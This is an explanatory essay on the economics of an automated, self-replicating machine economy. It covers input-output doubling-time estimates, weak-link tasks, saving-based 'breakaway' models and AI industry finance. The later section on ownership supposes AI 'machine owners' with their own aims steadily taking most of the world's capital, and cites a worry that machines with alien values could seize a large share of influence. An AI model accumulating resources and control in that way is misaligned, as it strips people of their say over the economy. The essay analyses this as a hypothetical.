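Suppose that steelmaking also needs human inspectors. Factories can't make inspectors, so in the long run steel output can grow only as fast as the number of inspectors, and the stock of machines can't grow faster than steel output. If equipment that uses up another 0.1 machines per tonne can replace the inspectors, this limit disappears and growth is 36%, a little less than before because of the extra machines used up.

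The calculation assumes that doubling every input doubles output. Trammell told the research group Epoch AI that economists typically find this roughly true for economies larger than a small city or country, partly because similar countries seem to gain little from trading with each other. He suspects that larger economies eventually gain more from specialisation than these estimates suggest, which would make growth faster. Limits on land and minerals would slow growth, because an economy can't double its best ore deposits.

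### The American economy as a machine for making machines

*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of essays, applies von Neumann's method to the 2017 American input–output tables, which cover 398 industries. It combines them with official figures on each industry's stock of equipment and buildings and how quickly these wear out. It also includes public roads, water systems and power plants, since private firms depend on them.

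A real factory uses up its steel at once but keeps its machines for years, so the calculation has to separate the two. Let x be the list of outputs of all industries, M the materials each industry uses per dollar of output, D the capital it must replace each year and B the capital it must have in place. When everything grows at the rate g and nobody consumes anything,

x = Mx + Dx + gBx

Output first covers materials and the replacement of capital, and the rest pays for expansion. Suppose an economy has a single industry, which needs 80 cents of capital for each dollar of yearly output. If 40 cents of that dollar goes to materials and 10 cents to replacement, the remaining 50 cents buys enough capital to produce another 62.5 cents of output, so the economy grows by 62.5% a year.

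For the real tables, with labour free and plants running as they do now, g is 0.61 a year. Compounded continuously, that rate doubles the economy in 1.1 years.

To account for the cost of replacing workers, the author added two industries, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces about four full-time workers because it works almost around the clock. Humanoid robots currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the $30,000 figure depends on mass production, though Tesla is aiming for less than $20,000. For computing, he relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that a thousand trillion operations a second would probably match a human brain. At that rate, one server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers.

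The table shows how long the economy takes to double as the author adds each complication to the ones above it.

| | Plants run as they do now | Around the clock, with maintenance | Every hour of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels cost twice as much | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
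| New capital takes time to install | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| People consume part of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

The author expects a robot economy to fall between the last two columns, which gives a doubling time of about one year with full reinvestment and one to two years otherwise.

Robots and data centres would hardly slow growth because they would make up only 1.4% and 0.5% of output. Heavy industry would take up much more. Machinery would grow from 1.1% of the economy to 17%, and construction from 5% to almost 20%. If robots and computing were ten times as expensive, the economy would still double in 2.1 years with plants running as they do now.

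But that test may be too easy. Carlsmith's plausible range covers four orders of magnitude, so if his central estimate is in the middle, the computing power required could be a hundred times higher. A $425,000 server would then replace only about one worker, and computing would no longer be a minor expense.

The result does not seem unique to the United States. With coarser data and free labour, doubling times in other rich countries range from about 1.0 years in France and Finland to 1.8 in Germany. This range excludes Ireland and Britain, whose figures the author considers unreliable.

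### Ore, energy and waiting

Fast growth would push mining companies toward poorer deposits. Copper ore averaged about 2% copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5% today. The author estimates that the poorest ore in use would fall to 0.37% copper if the economy doubled and to 0.15% if it grew tenfold. At around 0.1%, copper is bound up in ordinary rock instead of forming separate mineral grains, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium is far more plentiful, though, and could replace copper in most wiring and many motors. The author expects poorer metal ores to lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

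Energy is a bigger problem. Building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves, and burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. Switching entirely to electricity lowers the growth rate from 0.79 a year to 0.50 with nuclear power, or to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage. All three rates assume that plants run around the clock, and none allows for delays or consumption. The author agrees that four hours of storage isn't enough for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is probably too high.

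The doubled fuel and mining costs in the table above are meant to account for this switch, but they lower the rate only to 0.70. His summary is therefore more optimistic than his figures for an all-electric economy. If delays and consumption slowed the electric economy in the same proportion, it would double in three years or a little more. That is still far faster than an economy growing at 2% a year, which takes 35 years to double.

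The faster an economy grows, the more growth it loses while waiting for new capital to enter service. If capital produces at a rate a but takes L years to enter service, the growth rate satisfies g = a × e^(−gL). With a at 0.8 and a delay of one year, the growth rate is only 0.49. Doubling a raises it by about half, to 0.75, because the economy now forgoes more growth while materials are tied up in unfinished factories.

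The relevant delay is about half the construction time, since builders install much of the material near the end. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The delays assumed in the table average six months for buildings and one month for equipment, so robots wouldn't have to build faster than people already do.

Chip factories might be an exception. One reader of the series thought that doubling advanced chip output every year with current technology might be the real bottleneck. The author replied that chips would be a small part of the capital stock, and that firms could make up for long delays by starting more factories. But he had not studied the question in detail, and input–output tables are a poor guide to it, because they average the most advanced chip plants with much simpler ones.

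The bottom row of the table uses a standard model of saving, which implies that people would reinvest a little more than half of the output left after replacing worn-out capital. A two-year doubling time therefore assumes far more investment than the roughly 18% of GDP that Americans invest now, and it leaves open who would pay for it.

### Getting there from today's economy

Like the economy with too many machines and not enough steel, present-day America produces the wrong mix of goods for the fastest growth. It makes too many consumer goods and services and too little machinery and metal. The second part of the series examines how to change this mix fastest while people keep at least their current level of consumption. The best plan builds up heavy industry first, whatever the economy is meant to produce eventually, just as a driver on a long trip heads for the motorway even if the destination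 is nowhere near it.

The author measures progress by energy production, because everything needs energy and power plants take a lot of capital to build. With plants running around the clock and no delays, the first doubling of energy output takes 2.4 years, the second 1.4 and the third 1.1. With a half-year delay and half of GDP reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second 2.3. Tearing down shops and offices for their materials would save a few months at most.

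A self-reproducing sector could also start small. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of GDP in such a sector doubles total output in about five years, while investing only 0.1% doubles it in about twelve. The delay is this short because most of the sector's capital comes from its own growth rather than the initial investment.

In the fuller simulation, the number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth, with a long-run doubling time of about a year. The author compares this with Epoch AI's 2025 analysis of the parts supply for humanoid robots, which found that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand surged. That analysis used doubling times of 10 to 16 months, based on more established kinds of robot. The two estimates are similar for the first few years, but neither shows that the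 robots will be able to do the work.

An engineer who commented on the series estimated a much shorter time. The engineer thought that a machine shop staffed by people could duplicate its own equipment in about a year, and that a shop running around the clock with everything a fifth of the size could do it in about five weeks, because most processes go faster on a smaller scale. Ovens and electric motors, which an economy also needs, are exceptions.

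The third part of the series estimates how much faster growth could be if factories stopped using methods designed for expensive human workers. Firms could do without offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. With delays shortened to the best demonstrated times, these savings alone would raise the growth rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, a doubling time of about nine and a half months. They are the best-supported of the changes, since a factory without people clearly doesn't need these things.

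Firms could also build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so firms would gain little by making the machine last. They could also bring every plant closer to the standard of the best ones and use more robot labour in place of specialised equipment. All these changes together would cut the doubling time to about six and a half months.

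Older methods might speed growth even more. Factories in 1947 used more workers and less capital for each dollar of output, and with free labour the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as the economy of 2017. Choosing the best method from several past decades for each comparable product, along with the other savings, gives a doubling time of four and a half to five months. These faster estimates deserve much less confidence because industrial products have changed a great deal since 1947, and the evidence on how firms replace equipment with labour comes from small changes in wages, not from a fall of more than 90%.

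### One missing task can hold back the rest

All of these figures assume that machines can do every necessary job, so they are not evidence that machines will be able to. In the theory of automated production that Trammell and Korinek review, growth becomes explosive when capital can substitute well enough for labour across production as a whole. Until then, the tasks that still need people limit the rest of production.

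A simple formula shows how strict the limit can be. Suppose people do a tenth of the tasks in an economy and machines do the rest, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so that more of one task makes up poorly for too little of another. If machines become m times as productive and people don't improve, output is multiplied by

1 / (0.9/m + 0.1)

Machines that are ten times as productive raise output 5.3-fold, and machines a hundred times as productive raise it 9.2-fold. No improvement in machines can raise it more than tenfold. An economy that doubled every year would grow eightfold in three years, which is most of the way to that limit.

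In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". They calibrated a model of gradual automation to American economic history. In the model, growth speeds up over the next 75 years, but output is only about 4% higher in 2040 and only about 19% higher in 2060 than it would have been without the acceleration. Even when machines do most tasks and improve quickly, output depends on the tasks left to people, who improve slowly.

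Both results could be right. The last few tasks might take decades to automate, and the economy might then grow at the speed implied by the input–output tables. The disagreement is about how long automating those tasks would take. History is an imperfect guide because inventors used to automate one kind of work at a time, and AI that could learn almost any job would shorten the delay considerably. But anyone who expects the economy to double every year soon has to explain why no important task would resist automation, and the input–output calculation doesn't provide a reason.

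The kind of task left to humans also matters. If people insist on human dancers, machines can still multiply, because dancing lies outside Rebelo's core of capital goods and isn't needed to make things like steel. A chip factory technician whom no machine can replace is inside that core, and a shortage of such technicians would slow production of everything that uses chips. Human work could therefore remain a large part of the economy without slowing the machines' growth, but even a tiny amount could slow it if the production of capital goods depends on that work.

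The weak link could be a legal requirement rather than a lack of skill. If the law requires an official to approve every new mine, mining can expand only as fast as officials grant approval. The series' faster scenarios assume that regulatory delays disappear entirely. Governments could remove such limits by changing the rules, or keep them to slow growth.

### Measuring whether the loop has closed

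A factory can look fully automated but still depend on human work elsewhere. In the earlier example of an economy that makes machines and steel, suppose a machine and a tonne of steel each sell for $1,000. Each takes $700 of inputs to make, which leaves $300 for workers and owners of capital. Machine factories employ nobody, so their owners receive the whole $300. For each tonne of steel, workers receive $100 and owners receive $200.

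Machine-making depends on steelworkers even though it looks completely automated, because every machine contains steel, and so do the machines used up in making it. When all these purchases are traced back, $83 of the price of a machine and $208 of the price of a tonne of steel go to steelworkers. Capital earns the rest, which is 92% of the price of a machine and 79% of the price of steel.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) calls this percentage the network-adjusted private capital share. At 100%, a good contains no human work anywhere in its supply chain, which the paper calls a full self-replication loop. The calculation must include the labour used to build the machines. Otherwise, a factory without workers would score 100% even if people had assembled all its robots.

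If machines took over the steelworkers' jobs, both shares in the example would reach 100% together. Until then, the number of steelworkers would still limit the growth of both industries, even with a share of 92%. If machines multiplied and steelworkers became scarce, their wages could rise enough to lower that share.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks the network-adjusted share for electronics and the highest such share in any industry. In the July 1, 2026 edition, the electronics share was flat or slightly falling, and the highest share was below its peak from earlier this century. The researchers classed both as neutral evidence. Trammell gave Patel a figure of about one half for American computers and electronics, which is also a network-adjusted share. He called it very stable, and it is far from a closed loop.

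Other data support the same conclusion. Samuels and Senel (2026), two economists at the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, traced payments to workers and capital through American supply chains and found that investment relies heavily on workers without college degrees. Investment includes the buildings and equipment that a machine economy would have to make for itself, so if AI did only office work, much of that production would still need human workers.

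The wider evidence is mixed. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) covers twelve signs of a transformation. As of May, there was no evidence for seven, mild evidence for three and strong evidence for two. By July, one more had moved from none to mild. The two strong signs are capital's overall share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, both of which have been rising for a long time. A persistent trend counts as evidence, so a strong rating doesn't mean that AI caused the rise or that it was sudden. Growth in output and productivity remains ordinary.

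A rising network-adjusted share could also mislead. If chipmakers doubled their prices and kept the extra profit, capital's share of spending on electronics would rise, even though just as many people would be doing the work. A convincing sign that the loop was closing would be a share rising toward 100% in machinery, metals, construction, energy and electronics together, while those industries needed ever fewer hours of human work per unit of output and grew much faster than before.

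## Can accumulation pay for itself without workers' savings or human customers?

Even if machines could make every part of themselves, someone would have to give up output today to have more machines tomorrow. Some of that saving now comes out of wages, for example through pension contributions, and automation could cut wages before the owners of machines save enough to make up the difference. Automation could also reduce companies' sales, because people who lose their wages buy less. Economists have modeled both problems.

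### Saving out of machine income

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a draft from October 2026, Omer Edhan and Ziv Hellman ask when automation could finance its own continuation. Their economy has three inputs: ordinary capital K, human labour L and artificial labour Λ. Output is

Y = K^α × M^(1−α), with M = [(1−β)a^θ L^ρ + βΛ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

M combines human and artificial labour. Artificial labour does a share β of all tasks and people do the rest. The term a^θ measures how much AI helps people with the tasks they keep, and ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily artificial labour can replace people. Workers, owners of capital and owners of artificial labour each save a fixed fraction of their income.

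In the model, breakaway is the point at which saving from capital and artificial labour, excluding all workers' savings, covers the minimum investment required. That minimum is the amount needed to replace worn-out equipment, keep AI as capable as it is now and raise β at a required pace.

Automation can bring an economy closer to breakaway even while it lowers output, as in this example.

| | Before | After more automation |
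|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 98 |
| Income of capital and artificial labour | 70 | 78 |
| Saving from that income, at 60% | 42 | 46.8 |
| Investment needed | 45 | 46 |
| Surplus or shortfall | −3 | +0.8 |
| Wages | 30 | 20 |

If workers save a tenth of their wages, the 3 units they save exactly fill the gap in the first column. In the second column their saving falls to 2, but the owners no longer need it. People as a whole are worse off, since consumption falls from 55 to about 49 if all saving goes into investment.

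The model's production function gives almost exactly these incomes under fairly ordinary assumptions: capital earns 30% of income, ρ is 0.5, a^θ is 1, and there are 0.81 units of artificial labour for each unit of human labour. If artificial labour's share of tasks rises from 60% to 73%, output falls by 2% and machine income rises from 70 to 78. Output falls because the same stock of artificial labour must cover more tasks, while people crowd into fewer. The same change would have raised output if there had been more than 1 unit of artificial labour for each unit of human labour.

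An economy can also lose breakaway after reaching it. In the simplest version of the model, the cost of automating a further 1% of tasks is proportional to 1/(1−β), so it rises by almost half as β goes from 60% to 73% and keeps rising after that. Unless the required pace slows, each advance has to generate enough new saving to pay for the next, more expensive one.

Building more artificial labour always increases saving from machine income, but this helps the economy reach breakaway only if the extra saving exceeds the cost of upkeep. The effect on wages depends on how easily artificial labour replaces people. With capital earning 30% of income, total wages rise if the elasticity of substitution between human and artificial labour is below about 3.3 and fall if it is higher. Breakaway can therefore happen without falling wages. An economy could also automate nearly everything and still fail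 to reach breakaway if machine owners spent most of their income.

Edhan and Hellman add that investors who expect wages to shrink should plan ahead. If switching quickly to other sources of finance is expensive, they can benefit from relying less on workers' saving while it is still useful.

The model's weak point is that it takes the required pace of automation as given. A slower programme costs less, so the same economy could be past breakaway under a slow programme but not under a faster one. The model also includes no reason for anyone to automate tasks when doing so reduces output. Its saving rates depend on the kind of income rather than on the person, although a nurse with a pension fund receives both wages and dividends.

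The condition is still useful for judging forecasts of very fast growth. Suppose capital earns 40% of income, the top of its historical range, and investment takes 18% of output, as in the United States. Owners could fund all of that investment by saving 45% of their capital income. But in one scenario in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, people reinvest half of GDP, which is more than capital's entire income at a 40% share. If owners saved 60% of their capital income, capital would have to earn about 83% of all income to finance that investment alone. To reach that point, an economy would need a lot of saving from wages, or taxes.

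### When lost wages starve investment

*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) describes an economy in which accumulation always depends on workers' savings. People live for two periods. When young, they do unskilled work, save half their wage and invest it in machines and their own skills. When old, they spend everything the machines and skills earn. Machines and skills last one period, so each generation must build its own. Output is 10 × √(N × S), where S is skilled labour and N is unskilled labour plus the work of machines that can replace it.

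Machines then unexpectedly become ten times as productive. The table follows the example with the parameters printed in the paper.

| Period | Unskilled wage | Saved by the young | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5.00 | 2.50 | 17.5 |
| Machines improve | 2.27 | 1.13 | 38.6 |
| One period later | 1.58 | 0.79 | 19.5 |
| From then on | 1.58 | 0.79 | 14.1 |

Output more than doubles at first. But the better machines compete with young workers, who earn less and so save less, and the next generation starts with fewer machines and skills. One generation, which was old when the machines improved, gets a windfall, and every later one is worse off than if nothing had changed. (The paper's own figures differ a little. Sachs and Kotlikoff report a first fall in the wage from 5.10 to 2.53, and they say output settles above its original level. With the printed parameters it settles about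 a fifth below.)

All of this follows from one assumption, that the old invest none of their income. They receive 36 of the 38.6 units of output in the period when machines improve. In the breakaway model, this means the saving rate out of machine income is zero, so breakaway is impossible however good the machines are. If the old saved just 5% of their income, investment would not fall below its original level. Sachs and Kotlikoff propose that the government get the same result by taking part of the windfall and sharing it with the young and later generations.

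In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) find that the damage from better technology may take time to appear. In their model, code starts to stay useful for longer. At first this raises the demand for programmers, and wages, saving and investment rise. Later the stock of old code is so large that few people need new code, so wages fall and the young can afford less capital. Output can end up lower than it was before the technology improved.

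They also say this would not happen if families cared about their descendants as much as about themselves. Such families would behave like a single saver who lives forever, and would save more when a shortage of capital raised the interest rate. Benzell and colleagues think the evidence against such altruism is very strong. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, likewise find that better robots are more likely to harm later generations when the saving rate is low. Under some of their assumptions, small improvements do harm but large ones do good.

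*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes the opposite mechanism, in which AI capital moves income toward owners who save a lot, and their saving keeps the capital stock high. On this account, automation generates the saving that finances it, and workers also end up with higher wages.

Which mechanism dominates depends on what owners do with their income, and Caballero's assumption about this looks closer to the truth. Very rich people don't usually spend their whole fortune before they die, and companies reinvest profits whatever their shareholders' ages. Under-saving is a more serious risk if ordinary people own the machines and live on the income. In the example with machine income of 78, a fall in the saving rate from 60% to 50% would cut saving to 39, well short of the 46 needed. Spreading ownership could therefore delay breakaway, unless the scheme required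 people to keep part of their income invested.

### Companies that sell only to each other

Scott Alexander imagined an economy without human customers in *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). One company buys steel to make mining robots, and another buys mining robots to make steel. Each sells its product for money, or for the other's product at a low enough price. The two could keep trading and growing until the universe was full of steel and mining robots, whether or not anyone wanted them.

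The lack of human buyers would not by itself stop accumulation. Something has to absorb the output, but investment can do that, as in Korinek's economy without people. In the machine-and-steel economy from von Neumann's calculation, producers have just made 300 machines and 200 tonnes of steel, with each machine and each tonne worth $1,000. To grow by another 43%, the machine makers keep 214 machines and buy 86 tonnes of steel, while the steelmakers keep 114 tonnes and buy 86 machines. Each side pays the other about $86,000, and no output is left unsold even though no person has bought any.

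The accounts balance, but it is harder to explain why anyone would keep such a loop going. Alexander thought it would happen only by accident. He reasoned that the first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to those companies, and so on, so every company should serve some human want, at least indirectly. Nobody wants steel and mining robots for their own sake, so nobody would pay to start the loop. He also thought, though he wasn't certain, that human investors would ultimately own every company. If they never took any money out, their shares would have value only because they hoped to sell them to somebody else.

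He saw two ways around this argument. One is a long chain of companies in which each falls slightly short of what the next one wants. If each company delivers 99% of what its buyer wanted, a chain of a hundred delivers only 37%. He suggested this may have happened with a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit tiny delays between the two markets.

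Someone can also start such a loop deliberately. A philanthropist might set up an automated charity for mathematical research, much like Kulveit's foundation. Alexander wasn't worried about it, because an organisation with 0.1% of the money would steer only about 0.1% of the economy. That holds only while its share stays small. Even starting from 0.1%, a charity that reinvested everything and grew by 43% each period would own more than half of the economy after 43 periods if everyone else consumed half their surplus and grew by 21%.

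The economist Robert Murphy replied in *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (2016) that Alexander had forgotten about raw materials such as iron ore. Murphy argued that if people own these materials, robots can't multiply without human approval, and that governments could assign property rights in space, which nobody owns yet. A reader asked what would stop efficient robots from buying the materials.

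A loop can keep growing even though, as Murphy points out, it has to pay for its ore and the payment gives people an income. If mine owners charged 15% of the output of the machine-and-steel economy and consumed it, growth would halve, as before, but the economy would still double in under four periods. To stop the growth, the owners would have to refuse to sell, and an owner who refused would give up a large income while her neighbours accepted theirs. A separate problem, about prices, is whether companies that do have human customers would make what those customers want.

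### A firm that earns more by producing less

Displaced workers might lose out even if the economy kept serving people, because there could be less to buy. Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, models an economy where one firm is the only employer and the only seller. The firm has 50 units of capital and cannot get more. It can combine the capital with workers, or run it without them at a rate that rises as AI improves. Workers own nothing, live on wages and won't work for less than 2 units of output each.

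With Barkan's parameters, the firm at first produces about 96 units, pays 44 in wages and keeps 52. AI makes no difference until a unit of capital running alone can produce about as much as another unit would add alongside workers. The firm then quickly shifts its capital from working with people to running alone. By the time a unit of capital alone produces about 1.13 units of output, the firm has dismissed all its workers. It now produces only 57 units, but keeps all of them because it pays no wages.

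Output has dropped by about 40%, more than the 30% drop Barkan gives for the United States in the Great Depression. It recovers as AI improves further, and passes its old level when automation is about 1.7 times as productive as when the last worker left. Barkan worries that the economy might not get that far, because such a slump could set off a financial crisis and stop the research. A basic income would be of limited help in the meantime, since the economy would have less to share out.

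The other assumptions matter at least as much as the lack of competition, which Barkan stresses, because the same parameters give a similar fall in output under perfect competition. Competing firms would start at about 103 units and also end at 57. In both cases, AI makes it more worthwhile to run capital without workers, so the wage a worker can earn falls below 2 and people stop working. Because the capital stock is fixed, nothing replaces what they used to make.

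If the firm could invest its larger profit, the slump would be shorter. The firm would need about 70% more capital to return to its old output, and from then on its output would grow in proportion to its capital. Barkan leaves accumulation out, which is reasonable if AI improves much faster than companies can build. He also says that output doesn't fall for some parameter values. The model therefore supports the modest conclusion that higher profits from automation don't prove higher output. It also gives owners a motive to automate, which the breakaway model lacks, because they gain even when the economy produces less.

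### Who pays for AI now

On the available figures for 2025, the AI industry is far from financing itself. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, gives rough estimates of worldwide revenue at each stage of the industry.

| What companies sell | Revenue in 2025 | Main customers |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications, such as chatbots and coding assistants | $19 billion | Consumers, governments, businesses |
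| Access to AI models | $20 billion | Software developers, businesses |
| Tools for building AI systems | $6.4 billion | Firms that build AI systems |
| AI computing in the cloud | $27 billion | Model developers, toolmakers, other businesses |
| AI chips | $180 billion | Cloud companies, large model developers |

Chip sales were two and a half times all the other revenue combined, which was $72 billion. That $72 billion also had to pay for staff, electricity and buildings, and part of it was AI companies paying each other. Most of the money for the chips therefore came from older businesses' profits, new investors or loans. A few very large firms do most of the investing, so a good part of the finance is profit from businesses like advertising and online shopping, whose customers are people.

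Few of the AI industry's customers are people buying for themselves. Only the applications sell much to consumers and governments, and even there businesses account for part of the $19 billion. AI revenue therefore depends heavily on what businesses expect AI to do for them, and on AI firms' ability to keep raising money to pay each other. The industry still depends on human customers indirectly, since a bank that pays for an AI model serves people with bank accounts.

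An industry that invests more than it earns can still be profitable, because a chip bought this year will also earn money in later years. The ratio may also have changed a lot since 2025. *Measuring the AI Economy* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, estimates that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in both 2024 and 2025.

Whether the investment pays off depends on what AI capital can earn each year compared with what it costs to hold. Bontadini and colleagues use a standard formula for this cost:

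yearly cost = price × (required return + depreciation + yearly fall in the price of an equivalent machine)

(The last term has a minus sign in the draft, but the draft's derivation gives a plus.) Suppose a chip costs $1,000, investors want a 5% return, the chip loses 10% of its capacity a year, and equivalent new chips get 15% cheaper each year relative to other goods. The chip then has to earn $300 in its first year. A year later, an equivalent new chip costs $850 and has to earn only $255, so competition lowers the older chip's income too.

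The price of what chips produce has fallen much faster than 15% a year. The Bank of Canada paper estimates that raw computing capacity grew by more than 200% a year and quality-adjusted AI output by more than 2,000%. Given the growth in spending, these rates imply that a unit of computing got about 20% cheaper each year and a unit of AI output almost 90% cheaper. Most of the improvement came from better algorithms.

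A better chip makes older chips less valuable, but a better algorithm usually runs on the older chips too and lets them produce more. Chip owners can therefore do well even while the price of AI output collapses, if people want enough of the extra output. The rising rent of the H100 chip fits this explanation, but a shortage of chips could also explain it, and in that case rents would fall once manufacturers caught up.

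Companies plan to spend much more than they have spent so far. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on 'Scaling' AI*, cites plans for $5 trillion of data-centre investment from 2026 to 2030 and argues that the strategy behind them must fail and the bubble will burst. As a rough calculation, if companies spread this investment evenly over the five years and it depreciated at 30% a year, as GPUs do, they would end with a capital stock worth about $2.8 trillion. To cover depreciation and a required return of 5%, that stock would have to earn almost $1 trillion a year after running costs, or more than 13 times the industry's revenue in 2025. Buildings and power plants last longer than chips, which lowers the figure somewhat.

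Revenue would have to grow by about 70% a year until 2030 to get there, about half the rate at which spending on AI computing has been growing. This is possible but not assured, and Bontadini and colleagues project that revenue outside chips will reach about $1.9 trillion only in 2035. A large number alone does not support Storm's conclusion, which also requires that AI stop becoming more useful or that customers stop paying for the improvement.

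A fall in share prices wouldn't necessarily undo the investment. In Caballero's model, an economy can settle at a low or a high level of capital, and excessive optimism can move it from the low level to the high one. If investors lose their optimism before the capital stock passes a threshold, the economy falls back. If they lose it afterward, share prices drop but the capital stays, because owners' incomes are now high enough to maintain it. Chips are a hard case for this idea because they lose value quickly. At 30% annual depreciation, only about a sixth of their value is left after five years, so owners would have to keep replacing them out of income after outside investors had lost interest.

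### What would show breakaway

Breakaway concerns the whole economy. Income from capital and AI, after its owners had consumed what they wanted, would have to cover all replacement and new automation for several years in a row. One AI company paying for its own expansion would not be enough, because its customers might be paying out of wages or money they had raised from pension funds.

Nobody publishes that comparison. National accounts don't divide saving by the kind of income it came from, and they record AI under software, computers and data rather than separately. They also count most payments for AI services as the customer's running costs, so the income from AI capital appears at the company that owns the chips, even if a hospital or factory is using them. Bontadini and colleagues warn that this hides how far AI has spread. Statisticians could get closer to an answer by tracing how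 companies finance their AI spending and how much of their revenue comes from customers who aren't funded by investors.

The best evidence that an economy had passed breakaway would be that it kept building data centres, robots and power plants through a year when wages fell as a share of income, share prices dropped and lenders withdrew. An economy that still needed workers' saving would cut back on this investment.

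## Would human owners keep their share?

Saving out of machine income can make capital grow without workers, but that doesn't determine who will own the capital. In *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2014) starts from a model he calls naive, in which whoever controls today's resources also controls whatever those resources produce tomorrow. He tracks values instead of people, because one person or organisation can serve several aims. A value controls a resource if somebody is using the resource to serve it. Patient values, which are mostly about the distant future, call for reinvesting everything, while others call for spending now. The share controlled by values that call for spending falls each year until the most patient values control nearly everything, and then the shares stop changing.

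Historically, owners of capital have not kept their share. Christiano argues that this is because people have been the most important resource, and nobody can own the next generation. A family with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of world output, because most output goes to wages, and governments tax some of what the family receives. When its members die, their money passes to heirs or managers who want somewhat different things, and the family can't decide what other people's children will care about.

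Machine intelligence would reverse each of these. A family with 1% of all capital would own 1% of the machine workers and receive 1% of what they earn. It could give its machines its own aims, and a machine manager could stay in charge indefinitely or hand over to an exact copy. Politics might not reduce the family's influence either, if machines gained political representation and 1% of them shared its aims. Christiano thought it plausible, though far from certain, that the distribution of influence would become fixed soon after machines reached human level. He also worried that machines with alien values might take a large share during the transition.

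The model predicts that more patient owners will gain share from less patient ones, whether they are humans or machines. A human trust that reinvested everything would do just as well as a machine that did. The prediction also assumes that owners can reliably make machines pursue the owners' aims, and nobody has shown how to do that for very capable systems.

### An example with two owners

Suppose people own 99 units of capital, and AI systems that control resources themselves, called machine owners, own 1. All capital earns 20% a year. The machine owners reinvest all their income, while people reinvest half and spend the rest.

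| Year | Human wealth | Machine owners' wealth | Machine owners' share | Human wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 | 257 | 6 | 2% | 2.6 times |
| 25 | 1,073 | 95 | 8% | 11 times |
| 53 | 15,500 | 15,700 | 50% | 156 times |
| 75 | 126,000 | 868,000 | 87% | 1,270 times |
| 100 | 1.4 million | 83 million | 98% | 13,800 times |

People's share seems to change very little for 25 years, and then they lose most of it within two generations. The timing depends much more on how much people save than on the machine owners' starting share. If machine owners began with 0.01% instead of 1%, they would own as much as people after about 106 years. If people reinvested 90% of their income, they would keep the larger share for about 273 years.

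The example also treats people as a single saver. If 1 of their 99 units belonged to a family that reinvested everything, that family would always be as rich as the machine owners, whose share could never exceed half. So the human share vanishes only if no human owner saves as much as the thriftiest machine. Trammell and Patel expect some people to try. They predict that rich families will increasingly use trusts that stop heirs from spending quickly, because a family that squandered its capital could never earn it back by working. But a trust that never pays anything out is an odd kind of human wealth, and closely resembles Kulveit's foundation without an owner.

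### The most patient household

Economists had a version of Christiano's model long before computers could do much work. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient households would end up owning all capital. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version of this for households that earn wages and can't borrow against them. Suppose one household discounts the future at 3% a year and the others at 5%. While the return on capital is above 5%, everyone saves. Once accumulation pushes the return below 5%, the less patient households spend down their capital while the patient household keeps buying. The return settles at 3%, by which time the others own no capital and live on their wages.

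The return in a linear machine economy doesn't fall, which changes the outcome. The economist Takashi Hayashi describes this case as well: at a constant return, households split into a class whose wealth shrinks to nothing or to subsistence and another whose wealth grows without limit. The textbook rule for a household without wages is

growth of wealth = (r − ρ) / γ

where r is the return, ρ is the rate at which the household discounts the future, and γ measures how quickly additional spending loses its value to the household. With γ at 1 and a return of 20%, the patient household's wealth grows by 17% a year and the others' by 15%. Everyone belongs to the growing class, but the others' wealth halves relative to the patient household's about every 35 years.

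The less patient households would therefore be safe as long as growth lasted. If scarce land or energy eventually lowered the return to 3%, Becker's result would apply again, except that nobody would have wages to fall back on. Households that discount at 5% would run down their capital by about 2% a year.

In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin study an economy that people keep entering with no wealth. They find that in some cases the most patient still own everything, while in others less patient people keep some capital. Most newcomers today start out with their labour, but that would be worth little in a fully automated economy.

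### Forecasting well and saving a lot

Accurate forecasting, like patience, can increase an investor's share of wealth over time, because investors who forecast badly lose money to those who forecast well. The idea that markets therefore shift wealth toward accurate investors is called the market selection hypothesis. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed when it is true. Their main condition is that markets are complete, so that investors can trade claims on every possible event. Which investors survive then depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs.

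Two years later, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, set out a simple case in which each investor has a survival index:

index = log β − Σ p × log(p/q)

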